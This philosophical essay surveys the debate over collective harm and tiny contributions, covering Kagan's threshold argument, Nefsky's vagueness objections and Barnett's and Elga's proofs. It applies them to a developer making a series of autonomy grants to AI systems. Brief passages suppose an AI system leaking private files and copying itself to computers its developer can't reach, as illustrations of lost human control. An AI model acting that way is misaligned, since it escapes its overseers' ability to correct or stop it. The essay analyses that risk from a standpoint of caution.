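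There must also be a threshold that one act can reach. Hedden describes infinitely many people, each with a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. This fits the definition of a triggering case, but flipping one switch can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no individual has any chance of making a difference. The chicken and autonomy cases are not like this, but Hedden's example shows that a threshold for the group does not always give each member a chance of crossing it.

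Finally, the expected harm of a purchase is one bird only if each threshold triggers an order for as many birds as were sold since the last one. Dasinger reports Nefsky's point that a shop which sells a certain number of chickens need not order the same number again, since its marketing plans and the price of similar products also affect the order. If 25 sales triggered an order of only ten birds, the expected harm of a purchase would be 0.4 birds. Kagan's conclusion can still hold when the expected harm is somewhat less than one bird. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, buying a chicken is still wrong even if the expected harm is only about 0.01 birds.

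How much slippage is too much depends on the numbers. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, borrow a story from Alastair Norcross in which chocolate mousse owes its flavour to a chemical that cooks can get only by torturing puppies. One restaurant tortures a puppy for every ten orders, and another tortures one for every 100,000. Both have a threshold, but the expected harm of an order is a tenth of a puppy's torture at the first and a hundred-thousandth at the second. So the mere possibility that an act will cross a threshold doesn't show that the act is wrong.

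They make the same point with hamburgers. A steer yields about 4,560 two-ounce burgers, ignoring waste. Someone who eats one every Friday for thirty years eats about 1,560 and will probably never affect a steer. But a chicken feeds only two or three people, so someone who eats a chicken sandwich every week would cause a chicken's death about every other week.

Aylsworth and Pham add that an average American driver has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in the next month, and that avoiding the second restaurant would take more risk aversion than we usually demand of people. They misdescribe Kagan's method, which is risk-neutral. Under it, ordering the mousse is wrong only if torturing one puppy is worse than 100,000 diners having a slightly less delicious dessert. But they are right that we can't reach a general verdict without estimating the harm and its probability.

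### One unknown threshold in a hundred grants

In the earlier invented series of 100 autonomy grants, the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Suppose that one grant causes the whole rise, the other 99 have no effect, and the developer has no idea which grant is the threshold. Crossing the threshold adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, or 100,000 expected deaths. Each grant has a 1 in 100 chance of being the threshold, so the developer has to count 1,000 expected deaths against each one, even while being 99% confident that it is harmless.

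The group-size correction does not change this figure. If one particular permission is the dangerous one whatever else the developer does, the correction does not apply, since Kagan mentions in a footnote that group size is irrelevant in such cases. If the danger instead arises when the number of grants reaches some total, withholding grant 37 would leave 99 in place and prevent the danger only if the threshold were exactly 100. The developer should give this a probability of 1 in 100, and if it is true, withholding any one of the hundred grants would be enough.

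Unlike Kagan's shopper, a developer knows how many grants it intends to make. But to claim his exception for the buyer who knows that 66 others will buy, it would also have to know where the threshold lies. The claim would be sound if the developer had good evidence that the danger starts only above 200 grants, or if it knew that it had already crossed the only threshold. Dasinger distinguishes periodic thresholds, such as the butcher's, where another order always lies ahead, from singular thresholds, which can cause their damage only once.

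Kagan's argument does not settle whether the developer should make any of these grants. He could condemn buying chickens because he had already assumed that the total harm exceeds the total benefit. The formula is equivalent to (*g* − *B*)/*n*, so if the benefits of the whole series of grants outweigh its risks, the average grant is worth making. The risks of an individual grant can still outweigh its benefits. For example, a permission that saves users a few clicks may not be worth 1,000 expected deaths, even if the series as a whole is worthwhile because it speeds up medical research.

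### Some step, every step

People who use this argument can easily run together three claims:

- some step carries the harm;
- every step carries expected harm for someone who does not know where the threshold is;
- every step actually does harm.

Kagan supports only the first two. In triggering cases, it is nearly true by definition that the harm occurs at some step. As the number of buyers rises from 0 to 67, the number of crates goes up by one at 25 and again at 50. But it does not follow that any of the 67 people made a difference, and on Kagan's own account none of them did.

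The expected harm of a grant depends on what the developer knows when making it. A developer that later learns that grant 80 was the dangerous permission can truthfully say that grant 37 did no harm, but not that it carried no risk given what the developer knew at the time. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still driven unsafely. The no-difference argument requires the risk to be the same with or without the grant, so being confident that the grant probably changed nothing is not enough.

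Kagan supposes a threshold step with harmless steps around it. A critic who says that each of a developer's 100 grants did harm therefore goes beyond his argument. Kagan is cautious about how to describe acts with bad expected results. He acknowledges that most such acts in triggering cases turn out well overall, since the buyer enjoys her meal and no bird suffers for it. He writes that consequentialism "condemns" them but does not call them wrong or forbidden, and he leaves open what the condemnation amounts to.

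### When order matters

The order of a day's purchases doesn't matter because the butcher acts on the total. But autonomy grants take effect one at a time, and AI systems run under each grant before the developer decides on the next. Suppose the danger begins when 60 grants are in force. A developer that stops at 59 avoids it entirely. If the developer skips grant 60 but makes grant 61 a month later, it only delays the danger by a month. Skipping grant 5 would have caused the same delay if every later grant had gone ahead on schedule. Grant 60 is special because it is the developer's last chance to stop before the danger begins. When deciding on grant 5, the developer has 56 chances left, counting that decision.

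The order in which a developer grants permissions can also determine which one counts as the threshold step. Suppose an AI system can leak private files only if it has permission both to read them and to send messages outside the company. Whichever permission the developer grants second will create the danger, although withholding either would have prevented it. A reviewer who looks only at the newest permission will blame the second and treat the first as harmless.

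Earlier grants may also provide evidence about later ones. Suppose the developer is certain that one of the 100 grants will cause an immediate and obvious disaster, and considers each equally likely to be the one. After 36 grants without a disaster, the chance that the next grant causes it has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 64, because the threshold must be at one of the remaining 64. If the developer had instead started out thinking there was a 50% chance that there was no threshold, those 36 grants would lower its estimate of the total remaining risk from 50% to 39%, but raise its estimate of the risk from the next grant from 0.5% to about 0.6%.

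These calculations apply only if the developer would notice crossing the threshold. If a step raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.1%, there will probably be no catastrophe after it, just as after the earlier steps. After 36 uneventful grants of autonomy, the developer would have learned almost nothing about whether it had already taken that step.

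## Whether harm can grow without any step that makes things worse

Kagan's calculation needs a threshold, because each act's expected harm comes from its chance of crossing one. But harm might build up through a series of steps, none of which makes anything worse. Regan (2000), in *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms*, calls the belief that this can happen the "ex nihilo" claim, since the harm seems to come out of nothing, and he rejects it. If the claim were true of autonomy grants, a developer could make a hundred grants, each with an expected harm of exactly zero, and still end up with a catastrophe. The no-difference argument would then be right about each grant. Kagan could not use expected harm to condemn such acts, so he tries to prove that cases like this cannot exist.

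### Asking the victim

Kagan changes Parfit's story so that there is one victim and a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels no pain when every switch is off and is in agony when they are all on. Each switch adds so little current that he cannot tell whether it is on, so 778 switches feel the same to him as 777.

Now suppose someone asks the victim whether he is in pain. At level 0, with no switches on, he says no. If he can't perceive any difference between one level and the next, he has to give the same answer at level 1, then at level 2, and so on up to level 1,000. But at level 1,000 he is in agony and would obviously say yes. Kagan concludes that the victim must perceive a difference between at least one pair of neighbouring levels. Whoever takes the machine from the lower of those levels to the higher one makes his pain worse, so this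 is a triggering case after all.

The same reasoning applies to any experience that differs noticeably between the start and end of a series. If enough pollution turns a blue sky grey, people's descriptions of the sky must change at some point as the particles accumulate. Kagan infers that some particle changes how the sky looks.

Kagan expects the victim's answers to change gradually. The victim would probably become less confident that he is in no pain, then unsure, and then report a discomfort too mild to call pain. But there would still be a lowest level at which he hesitated, and Kagan counts that as a perceptible difference. The difference might be very slight. If the victim were asked a hundred times at each level, he might mention mild discomfort ten times at one level and eleven at the next.

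Pain can also get worse just by lasting longer. To rule this out, Kagan asks how the same person would have answered at the same moment if the machine had been at a different level.

Someone might object that the victim's answers only let an observer infer that two neighbouring levels differ, which nobody denied, since the current is stronger at one of them. Kagan replies that the victim is reporting spontaneously how he feels, so a difference between his reports indicates a difference in his pain. He admits that the victim might never notice this difference by comparing levels 66 and 67 directly. But the victim might find that level 67 feels different from level 0 and that level 66 does not. Similarly, people may see how two complicated shapes differ only after comparing each with a third.

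Some readers may hesitate to call such a difference perceptible. Kagan offers them an alternative description, which he credits to Caspar Hare, on which levels 66 and 67 feel different whether or not anyone can perceive the difference. Kagan prefers his own description but thinks either would do, because he only needs some switch to change how much pain the victim feels. Accepting Hare's description would move him some way towards Parfit's view that pain can change without anyone noticing, which he had found hard to believe.

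Kagan also answers the complaint that he is using pure reasoning to settle a question for psychologists. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a series of answers that starts with "no" and ends with "yes" must change somewhere. He thinks it is part of the concept of an immediate report of experience that different reports indicate different experiences. Psychologists still have to explain why people overlook such small differences. The claim about the series of answers is very hard to deny, and most of the dispute concerns the step from what the victim says to what he feels.

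### Nefsky's objections

One of Nefsky's objections in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) is that the victim may only answer yes or no while his pain rises very gradually, so he has to change his answer somewhere even if he feels no difference at that point. Similarly, someone who sorts a long series of paint samples into a blue pile and a green pile has to put two neighbouring samples in different piles, even if she can't tell them apart.

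Kagan's hesitant answers make this objection harder to press. If reports of discomfort become steadily more frequent as the current rises, the victim's experience is probably changing. But Parfit holds that pain can worsen without the sufferer noticing, and a rise from ten reports in a hundred to eleven fits his view at least as well as the view that the victim perceives a difference. The rise could also mean that the victim has become slightly more willing to use the word "discomfort".

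Nefsky then restates the argument without reports. At level 0 the victim is not in pain. If he is not in pain at one level, and the next level feels the same, then he is not in pain at the next level. So he is not in pain at level 1,000. In this form, the argument is a sorites, a paradox in which steps that each seem too small to change how something is classified lead from a clear case to its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it comes from an ancient puzzle about vague terms, which have no clear boundaries. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains makes a heap.

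Most people who hear this puzzle conclude that something has gone wrong, not that a heap must begin at an exact number of grains. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Nefsky accuses Kagan of treating a sorites as a straightforward proof that boundaries cannot be vague. Kagan's argument shows that several plausible claims cannot all be true, but he needs a further reason to reject the particular claim that every level feels like the one before.

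Kagan says in a footnote that his argument does not solve the sorites paradox, because someone who denies that a single grain can make a heap can still accept that the grain makes a perceptible difference. This distinction is fair, but he conflates the two questions in his proof by treating a change in whether the victim says he is in pain as evidence of a change that the victim perceives.

Nefsky also denies that there has to be a trigger. She suggests that in Kagan's fishing village there may be no sharp boundary between a fish stock that can replace itself healthily and one that can't. If so, catching one more fish never moves the stock from the first condition to the second, no villager has any chance of catching a fish that does, and the expected harm of catching an extra fish is zero.

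Her last example concerns sudden changes. A machine displays voltage only in whole kilovolts, and someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the voltage is within the machine's margin of error of one kilovolt, the display could change from 0 to 1 at any moment. When it changes probably depends on the mechanism or the surroundings. So even if the display changes just after the latest tiny increase, it might well have changed without it. Nefsky makes the same point about the torturers. If a victim's pain jumps just after someone turns a switch, some other factor might have caused the jump anyway.

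In her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky uses the failure of other solutions to support her own view that an act can help without making a difference. Some later writers regard her case against Kagan as decisive. Fanciullo, for example, cites her reasons and says the claim that each contribution might make a difference is untenable.

### Where a vague word stops applying

Gunnemyr argues in *Making a vague difference* (2024) that Nefsky's objections leave open whether Kagan's conclusion is true. An earlier version of the paper is a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021). He accepts that the proof is a sorites and asks what the main theories of vagueness imply about it. Suppose that with 120 switches on, it is unclear whether the victim's sensation counts as pain.

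On the epistemic view, which Timothy Williamson defends, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. There is an exact number of switches at which "he is in pain" becomes true, but nobody, including the victim, knows what it is. Supporters of this view can keep ordinary logic, but they have to accept the surprising claim that every vague word has an exact boundary.

Supporters of three-valued logic say that at 120 switches the statement is indefinite, meaning neither true nor false. This creates two exact boundaries, one between false and indefinite and another between indefinite and true.

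Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, think that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings and that nobody has chosen between them. Pain might start at 110 switches on one meaning and at 125 on another. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable meaning. On every meaning, some switch takes the victim from no pain to pain, so it is true that some switch does this. But which switch does it differs between meanings, so it isn't true of any particular switch that it does.

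Some theories also hold that truth comes in degrees. Regan explains that on these theories, the claim that one more step changes nothing is almost true at every step, but never completely true. If each of a thousand steps made "he is not in pain" a thousandth less true, the sentence would go from completely true to completely false without a large change at any step.

On all of these theories, it is wrong to say that a victim who is not in pain at one level is never in pain at the next. Gunnemyr considers other ways out of the paradox and finds them worse. Peter Unger accepted the strange conclusion and denied that heaps exist, which in this case would mean denying that the victim is in agony. Bertrand Russell thought that arguments containing vague words are neither valid nor invalid. But the steps in the proof use little more than the rule that if A is true, and B is true whenever A is,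 then B is true, and it would be hard to reason about anything without that rule. So if we have to reject one of the claims, it should be the claim that no switch takes the victim into pain, as Kagan thought.

This helps Kagan less than it appears to, because the victim may not be able to feel the boundary of the word "pain". On Williamson's view, the boundary of a vague word depends on how people use it. If English speakers started to use "pain" for milder sensations, the boundary might move from 120 switches to 110, even though every level would feel the same as before. The 120th switch could therefore make "he is in pain" true without the victim feeling any difference. If only perceptible differences in harm matter morally, as Kagan assumes for pain, crossing such a boundary harms nobody.

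Kagan sometimes seems to rely on a simpler argument, that if every level felt like the one before, the last would feel like the first. This argument wouldn't depend on the word "pain". But it assumes that "feels the same as" is transitive, so that it carries over from each level to the next, and most philosophers deny this. In the series of paint samples, each one can look the same as its neighbour although the first looks blue and the last looks green. Diana Raffman is among the few who argue that looking or feeling the same is transitive, so the assumption isn't hopeless, but Kagan would have to defend it.

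Comparing each level with level 0 gives a better argument. The victim can't tell level 1 from level 0 but can easily tell level 1,000 from it, so it seems there must be a first level that feels different. Gunnemyr replies that for some levels, such as 66 to 70, it may be indeterminate whether they feel different from level 0. It may also be indeterminate where this range begins, where the range of its possible starting points begins, and so on without end.

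He imagines a victim with three buttons, marked "yes", "no" and "indeterminate", who presses "indeterminate" at every stage of the questioning. This possibility is hard to rule out, though it requires a great deal of indeterminacy. Suppose we asked a real victim only whether the current level felt different from level 0. At some level he would press a different button for the first time, and Kagan could ask what explains that except a change in how he felt. Nefsky would answer, as before, that the victim had to change buttons somewhere.

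Gunnemyr concludes that Kagan has not shown that every alleged imperceptible-difference case is a triggering case, and that Nefsky has not shown that some are not. Defenders of individual responsibility can also look for arguments that do not require finding a sharp boundary, as Zach Barnett and Adam Elga have since done.

### Vague words for graded harms

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell responded to Nefsky with an argument that does not require the victim to perceive anything. In his view, philosophers often call a harm vague when it is really graded, meaning that it gets worse by small amounts. For example, a person has a definite number of hairs even when it is unclear whether to call them bald. He argues that vagueness is in our descriptions, not in the world, and that what matters morally is in the world.

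When the villagers overfish, it may well be vague when the stock stops being "healthy". But the villagers depend on how many fish there will be next year, and each fish has a definite number of offspring. Even while it is unclear whether the stock is healthy, each extra fish they take, or every few fish, leaves it a little less able to recover. The harm therefore grows at definite steps, even though no step marks the point where the stock stops being healthy.

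Chappell treats pain the same way. People who are bad at introspection might be unable to distinguish two levels of pain and still suffer more at one than at the other. He sees no reason why their ability to compare the two should matter more than how much each one hurts. This helps with Nefsky's objection about forced answers, because whether the victim's answers change no longer matters. But it requires giving up Kagan's assumption that a difference in pain has to be perceptible, so it will not persuade readers who find unnoticeable pain absurd.

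He replies to the kilovolt example that Nefsky confuses the last increase with the increase that was needed. Suppose the display changes at 1,000 units, the dial is at 990 and a fluctuation adds 12. The display changes. It would also have changed with the dial at 988, but not at 987, so the fluctuation has lowered the threshold on the dial to 988 without making it vague.

Chappell is not quite right to add that some earlier increase was therefore responsible for the change. With the dial at 990, removing any single unit leaves 989, which is still enough to change the display, much as none of Kagan's 67 shoppers made a difference to the butcher's order. But someone deciding whether to add a unit doesn't know how large the fluctuation will be. If it is equally likely to be any whole number from −50 to 49, the chance that the display changes is 40% with the dial at 990 and 41% at 991. Random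 disturbances like this spread the risk over many steps, and each step within their range still adds some. Similarly, if an AI system causes an accident during a power cut, its developer can't show that the system's permissions were harmless by pointing out that the power cut triggered it.

Fairness is a harder case for Chappell. In the discussion below his post, a commenter raised an example of Nefsky's in which two people with equal claims divide millions of gallons of water. An extra drop for one of them doesn't seem unfair, but a large enough difference does. Fairness here seems to depend on whether the shares are roughly equal, which is vague. Chappell admits that this example is more compelling. He suggests that each extra drop might make the division very slightly less fair, or that there might be a sharp line between fair and unfair that nobody can know. He also doubts that fairness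 matters in itself, though many people would disagree.

Chappell's general argument relies on the world being fundamentally precise. *Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, considers the possibility that it is not. In cases with no sharp cutoff, the facts themselves may leave open whether a collection of acts is harmful, or whether one more act plays any part in causing the harm. Asking whether an act makes a difference, or calculating its expected results, may then be no use. The article proposes instead that people have a reason not to make harm more secure, even if their acts neither settle the outcome nor affect its probability in any straightforward way.

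Gunnemyr uses the same idea in his thesis, where an act makes an outcome more secure by bringing it closer to happening or taking it further from not happening. If 700 switches already leave the victim in agony, turning on another does not change that, but one more person would now have to hold back to spare him. An extra permission could likewise give a developer more to undo to make a system safe again. This gives the developer some reason to refuse the permission, even if no fact settles whether it contributes to the harm. But the reason is hard to weigh against the permission's benefits, because it is unclear how much being one step further from safety matters. An expected harm of 1,000 deaths is at least a quantity that the developer can compare with something else.

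### Deaths and loss of control

Nefsky's critique bears less on catastrophes that consist of deaths than on some others. Suppose there are 101 versions of the same year, which differ only in how many autonomy grants a developer has made, from none to 100, and in what follows from that. Nobody dies in the version with no grants, and 10 million people die in the version with all of them. At least one pair of neighbouring versions must have different numbers of deaths, because if every version had the same number as the one before, the last would have the same number as the first. The same reasoning might fail for "feels the same as", since each version could feel the same as the one before even though the last feels different from the first.

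The vagueness of "mass death" doesn't affect this argument. Nobody can say exactly how many deaths the term requires, but the harm consists of the deaths, not the label. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's perception either, because a death is a harm even if nobody can trace it to a particular permission. It doesn't establish how many permissions change the number of deaths, or by how much.

The other kind of catastrophe, lasting loss of human control over AI systems, is much vaguer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes questions we merely lack the means to answer from questions that are themselves incomplete, such as how many grains of sand make a heap. No investigation could settle an incomplete question, and whether humans have lost control may sometimes be such a question.

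Suppose that AI systems run a country's electricity, payments and hospitals. At first, people could take back control of them within a day. Each new grant of autonomy adds another day, because staff forget how to do the work and the systems come to depend on one another. After 100 grants, taking back control would take more than three months, far longer than the country could manage without these services. Most people would say that humans were in control at the start and had, for practical purposes, lost control by the end. But it would be odd to say that they lost it when the time needed rose from 30 days to 31.

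Chappell would say that the harm depends on the number of days people would need to take back control, and that every grant increases it. An extra day matters in an emergency when people need to act quickly, and the harm may then be a number of deaths after all. This answer seems right to the extent that loss of control is bad because of its consequences. Nefsky has a stronger case if it is also bad in itself, because people ought to govern their own affairs. Being in control would then be more like having a fair share of the water. It isn't obvious that people govern themselves any less when they would need 31 days instead of 30 to take back the electricity supply, but they plainly do when they can't take it back at all.

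Some ways of losing control are not vague in this respect. If an AI system copies itself to computers its developer can't reach, there is normally a fact about whether the copy exists and is running. A permission that makes such copying possible can therefore be a threshold step of the kind Kagan describes, even if people disagree about whether a single stray copy counts as loss of control.

The main theories of vagueness do not support the excuse that, because nobody can identify the grant of autonomy at which humans lose control, a developer's own grant cannot be the one.

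| View of vagueness | When "humans are in control" stops being true | What is true of a grant made where the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic view | At one exact grant, which nobody can identify | It may be that grant |
| Three-valued logic | It becomes indefinite at one grant and false at a later one | It may be one of those two grants |
| Supervaluationism | At some grant, although no particular grant is the one | It is neither true nor false that this is the grant |
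| Degrees of truth | Gradually, over many grants | It makes the statement slightly less true |

On any of these views, the developer can't accurately say that its grant leaves human control exactly as it was. It could use Gunnemyr's point and reply that crossing the boundary of a phrase harms nobody. But then it has to say what does matter, such as how long people would take to regain control, and in this example each grant lengthens that time. The excuse would work for a grant that affected neither human control nor the time needed to regain it, but the developer would need evidence about that particular grant.

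The developer also cannot wait for a clear sign that it has reached the boundary, because on most of these views there is no such sign. It can instead set its own exact limit well before the answer becomes unclear, for example by refusing any grant that would leave people needing more than two days to take over. Choosing two days over three would be partly arbitrary, and the first grant to exceed the limit might do very little harm, but the developer would know when to stop.

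## Proofs that do not depend on a sharp boundary

Nefsky objected to Kagan's reliance on the victim's reports and to his level-by-level reasoning from no pain to agony. Philosophers who agreed with Kagan's conclusion wanted an argument that would work on any theory of vagueness and even if people are poor judges of their own pain.

Hedden argues from the meaning of comparisons that "exactly as painful as" is transitive, like every other relation of the form "exactly as F as". If each level of the machine were exactly as painful as the one below, the top level would be exactly as painful as level 0, which it plainly isn't. Neighbouring levels could differ slightly in pain even if the victim can't tell them apart, just as two objects can differ in temperature by less than a thermometer registers.

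Larry Temkin has questioned whether comparisons have to be transitive. Suppose "larger" means "heavier or taller". Ann could be larger than Ben because she is heavier, and Ben larger than Cal because he is taller, even though Cal is both heavier and taller than Ann. Hedden replies that "larger" doesn't work that way, but he admits the dispute is hard to settle.

### Barnett's staircase

In *No Free Lunch* (2018), Barnett returns to the thirsty travellers and the claim that a single drop of water cannot make anyone's suffering better or worse. He calls this claim No Small Improvement. He moves water around a large group instead of adding drops to one canteen until its owner clearly feels better.

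In one version, 10,000 travellers share 5,000 pints of water, and each has a canteen that holds one pint, or 10,000 drops. Suppose someone distributes the water in the way that relieves the most suffering. At least 5,000 canteens then contain some water, so taking one drop from each yields at least half a pint for a traveller who needs more. If single drops make no difference, that traveller suffers less and nobody suffers more, so the original distribution cannot have relieved the most suffering. Barnett concedes that someone who thinks suffering is imprecise by nature may deny that there is a best distribution.

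His staircase argument does not need a sharp boundary. The travellers come to a staircase with 10,000 steps. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the one on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. One traveller stands on each step. Before they drink, the traveller on step 1 suggests that everyone else move down a step while she goes to the top. The others lose one drop each and she gains 9,999. If one drop makes no difference, she suffers far less and nobody suffers more, so the total suffering falls. But there is still one traveller on every step. If thirst affects them all alike, swapping places cannot have reduced the total suffering, so one drop must sometimes make a difference.

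The same argument applies to torture machines. Suppose there are 1,001 victims, one at each level from 0 to 1,000. Each victim then moves up one level, except the one at level 1,000, who moves to level 0. If moving up one level never makes anyone worse off, this change reduces the total pain, even though there is still one victim at every level.

The argument doesn't depend on asking the travellers how they feel or on reasoning drop by drop from thirst to relief. It does require a Pareto principle, which here means that total suffering falls if one person's suffering falls and nobody else's changes. Barnett finds this principle hard to deny.

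Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, begin by making his argument stronger. Suppose that one drop never makes a difference but two drops do, and that three travellers can share six drops in these ways:

| Arrangement | Alice | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 drops | 2 drops | 1 drop |
| B | 2 drops | 1 drop | 3 drops |
| C | 1 drop | 3 drops | 2 drops |

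In each move, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, two people lose one drop each and the third gains two. According to the Pareto principle, each move reduces the total suffering. The travellers could therefore reduce their suffering three times and end up where they started.

### Whether a group can suffer more when no member does

Carlson and colleagues then question the Pareto principle. Barnett assumed that a group's suffering cannot change unless some member's does. A defender of No Small Improvement could deny this and say that the 9,999 travellers who move down a step suffer more as a group, even though none of them suffers more individually. This increase would cancel out the relief of the traveller who goes to the top.

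Some mental states do seem to increase in a group without increasing in any member. If committee members disagree and one becomes more confident of her own view, the committee may become more confused although no member does. Suffering seems different, because somebody has to feel it. But critics of No Small Improvement can't easily insist that every change in suffering must be noticeable, since they believe that a single drop can change how much a person suffers.

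A defender who gives this answer can also explain why people should pour in their pints. Each pint would relieve the group without relieving anyone in it. This resembles Parfit's view that people can act wrongly as members of a group, except that here the victims form the group.

Carlson and colleagues nevertheless reject No Small Improvement, using a case with only two people. Suppose that 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever affects anyone's suffering, and that Dee and Ed have 500 drops each. If they have 600 and 401 instead, Dee suffers less, and Ed, who has lost only 99 drops, suffers the same. If they then have 501 each, Ed has gained 100 drops and suffers less, while Dee has lost 99 and suffers the same. Both changes reduce the pair's suffering, so they must suffer less with 501 drops each than with 500. But each has gained only one drop, which is too little to affect either person's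 suffering, so it is hard to believe that the pair suffers less.

With only two people, there is no larger group whose suffering might have risen in the meantime. The argument also works if the limit is vague. Suppose that a change of fewer than 90 drops never matters, a change of more than 110 always does, and anything in between is unclear. Dee and Ed can then go from 500 drops each to 611 and 411, and then to 522 each.

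Martin Montminy also replied to Barnett, in 2022. He rejects both Barnett's view and No Small Improvement, because he thinks that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether a tiny contribution makes any difference. Elga's *Against the no-difference argument* (2023) cites Montminy and Carlson's group as challenging the same premise, the Pareto principle.

### Elga's lottery

Elga avoids relying on principles about groups by using only one victim. His "discomfort machine" works like Kagan's torture machine, except that its level equals how many of a thousand people raise a hand. Each person decides independently, and only the victim's well-being is at stake.

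In this case, the no-difference argument relies on two claims:

- No Threshold: no level is worse for the victim than the level below it.
- Permissible: if only one person's well-being is at stake, and that person is no worse off in any possible state of the world if you act than if you don't, you may act.

A state of the world here is whatever you don't control, which is how many other people raise their hands. Elga argues that the two claims cannot both be true, using three premises:

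- Harm: if you may subject a victim to one prospect instead of another, it is not worse for the victim than the other.
- Worsen: a prospect gets worse if you replace a chance of one outcome with an equal chance of a much worse outcome and leave all the other chances the same.
- Endpoints: level 1,000 is much worse than level 0.

A trade of lottery tickets illustrates Worsen. Nobody should trade a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of a year of extreme discomfort. The trade would be just as foolish if both tickets also offered the same chances of other prizes, even prizes that nobody could compare with money or discomfort.

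A four-level machine is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose level 3 is much worse than level 0, and a fair draw determines whether zero, one or two other people raise their hands.

| Other hands raised | Level if you keep your hand down | Level if you raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

1. In every row, raising your hand moves the victim up one level. By No Threshold, he is not worse off in any row.
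2. By Permissible, you may therefore raise your hand.
3. By Harm, an equal chance of levels 1, 2 and 3 is therefore not worse for him than an equal chance of levels 0, 1 and 2.
4. Levels 1 and 2 each have a one-in-three chance whatever you do. Raising your hand only replaces a one-in-three chance of level 0 with a one-in-three chance of level 3. By Endpoints and Worsen, this is worse for him.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so if the three premises are true, No Threshold and Permissible cannot both be true. On the full machine, raising your hand replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 0 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 1,000 and leaves the chances of the levels in between unchanged.

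Elga describes this as a variation on the staircase, in which the possible results of one lottery replace the many people on the steps. He never assumes that if one level is painless, the next one is too. The conclusion is compatible with different theories of vagueness. A supervaluationist can accept that some level is worse than the one below and still deny that this is true of any particular level, so the proof is consistent with the kind of indeterminacy Montminy describes.

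### Which premise an opponent could reject

Endpoints is stipulated in the example, so an opponent who rejects it is describing a different machine. Opponents may be more tempted to reject Worsen. They could compare the two options row by row and point out that raising your hand doesn't make the victim worse off in any row.

Imagine a second machine that gives levels 3, 1 and 2 in the three rows when you raise your hand. Compared with keeping your hand down, this leaves two rows unchanged and takes the victim from no discomfort to horrible discomfort in the other, which is clearly worse for him. But when you raise your hand, both machines give him a one-in-three chance of each of levels 1, 2 and 3. The opponent has to say that raising your hand makes his prospects worse on the second machine but not on the first, and it is hard to see why the victim should care about the difference.

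Rejecting Harm means saying that it is permissible to give someone a worse prospect even when no one benefits. An opponent might accept this when the prospect is only very slightly worse, but would then be conceding that the act makes the victim's prospects worse and would have to argue that the change is too small to matter.

Permissible is easier to reject. Some philosophers believe that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Two very different careers may be like this, since a small pay rise in one might not settle which is better. Hedden points out that, if parity is possible, a series of outcomes can get worse from start to finish although no outcome is worse than the one before. Someone who believes this could keep No Threshold and reject Permissible, but would then have to give up the no-difference argument, which needs both.

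The opponent could try to repair the argument by allowing an act only if it leaves the victim exactly as well off as without it, in every state. They would then also have to claim that every level is exactly as bad as the next, and the same lottery shows that these two new claims cannot both be true.

Another way to resist sorites arguments is to accept each small step but ban repeated steps. On this view, taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, as long as you don't do it repeatedly. Barnett (2019) objects that whether something is a heap would then sometimes depend on whether its grains came from other heaps. In any case, this ban doesn't block the lottery argument, which uses No Threshold once for each possible result of a single draw and never applies it to the result of an earlier step.

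### How much the proof establishes

If we keep Permissible, Elga's proof implies that some level is worse than the one below. It doesn't identify that level or show whether the harm comes in one large jump or a thousand small ones. Carlson and colleagues similarly argue that Barnett's conclusion about the desert, that the travellers will suffer more if he keeps his pint, follows only if his own pint crosses a threshold.

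The proof also does not show that raising your hand is always wrong. If you think every number of other hands from 0 to 999 is equally likely, then Harm, Worsen and Endpoints imply that you may not raise yours. But if you know that exactly 400 others will raise theirs, you face no lottery, and the proof does not settle whether level 401 is worse than level 400. If you think every number from 400 to 499 is equally likely, raising your hand replaces a 1 in 100 chance of level 400 with a 1 in 100 chance of level 500. Raising it is then worse if level 500 is much worse than level 400.

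Elga sets aside people who admit that an act has some chance of doing harm but think the chance is too small to affect whether they may act. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell accuses such people of "rounding to zero", but they need a separate answer.

These arguments also do not settle how much a tiny difference matters when it is spread over many people. Barnett adds an empty canteen at the bottom of his staircase and one more traveller. If the travellers stand in alphabetical order, Zoe is at the bottom and gets nothing. Moving her to the top gives her a pint and takes one drop from each of the others. Many people would think her pint matters more than 10,000 separate drops, yet both arrangements leave one traveller on every step. Barnett leaves the question open, but Alex Voorhoeve's theory of competing claims offers a reason to move her. None of the others would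 be entitled to take one drop if someone else lost a pint as a result, so their claims are too weak to count against Zoe's.

### A developer's lottery

A developer faces a similar lottery when it doesn't know how many other autonomy grants will be in force alongside its own. Rivals may add some, and the developer may later withdraw others. In the earlier example of the country that depends on AI systems, each grant adds a day to the time people would need to take back control.

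Suppose a developer claims that no single grant of autonomy leaves people worse off than the one before, and thinks every number of other grants from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If only the number of grants matters, making one more replaces a 1 in 100 chance of no grants, where people could regain control within a day, with a 1 in 100 chance of 100 grants, where they have, for practical purposes, lost it. The other chances stay the same. The prospect for human control is therefore worse, regardless of which grant ends it.

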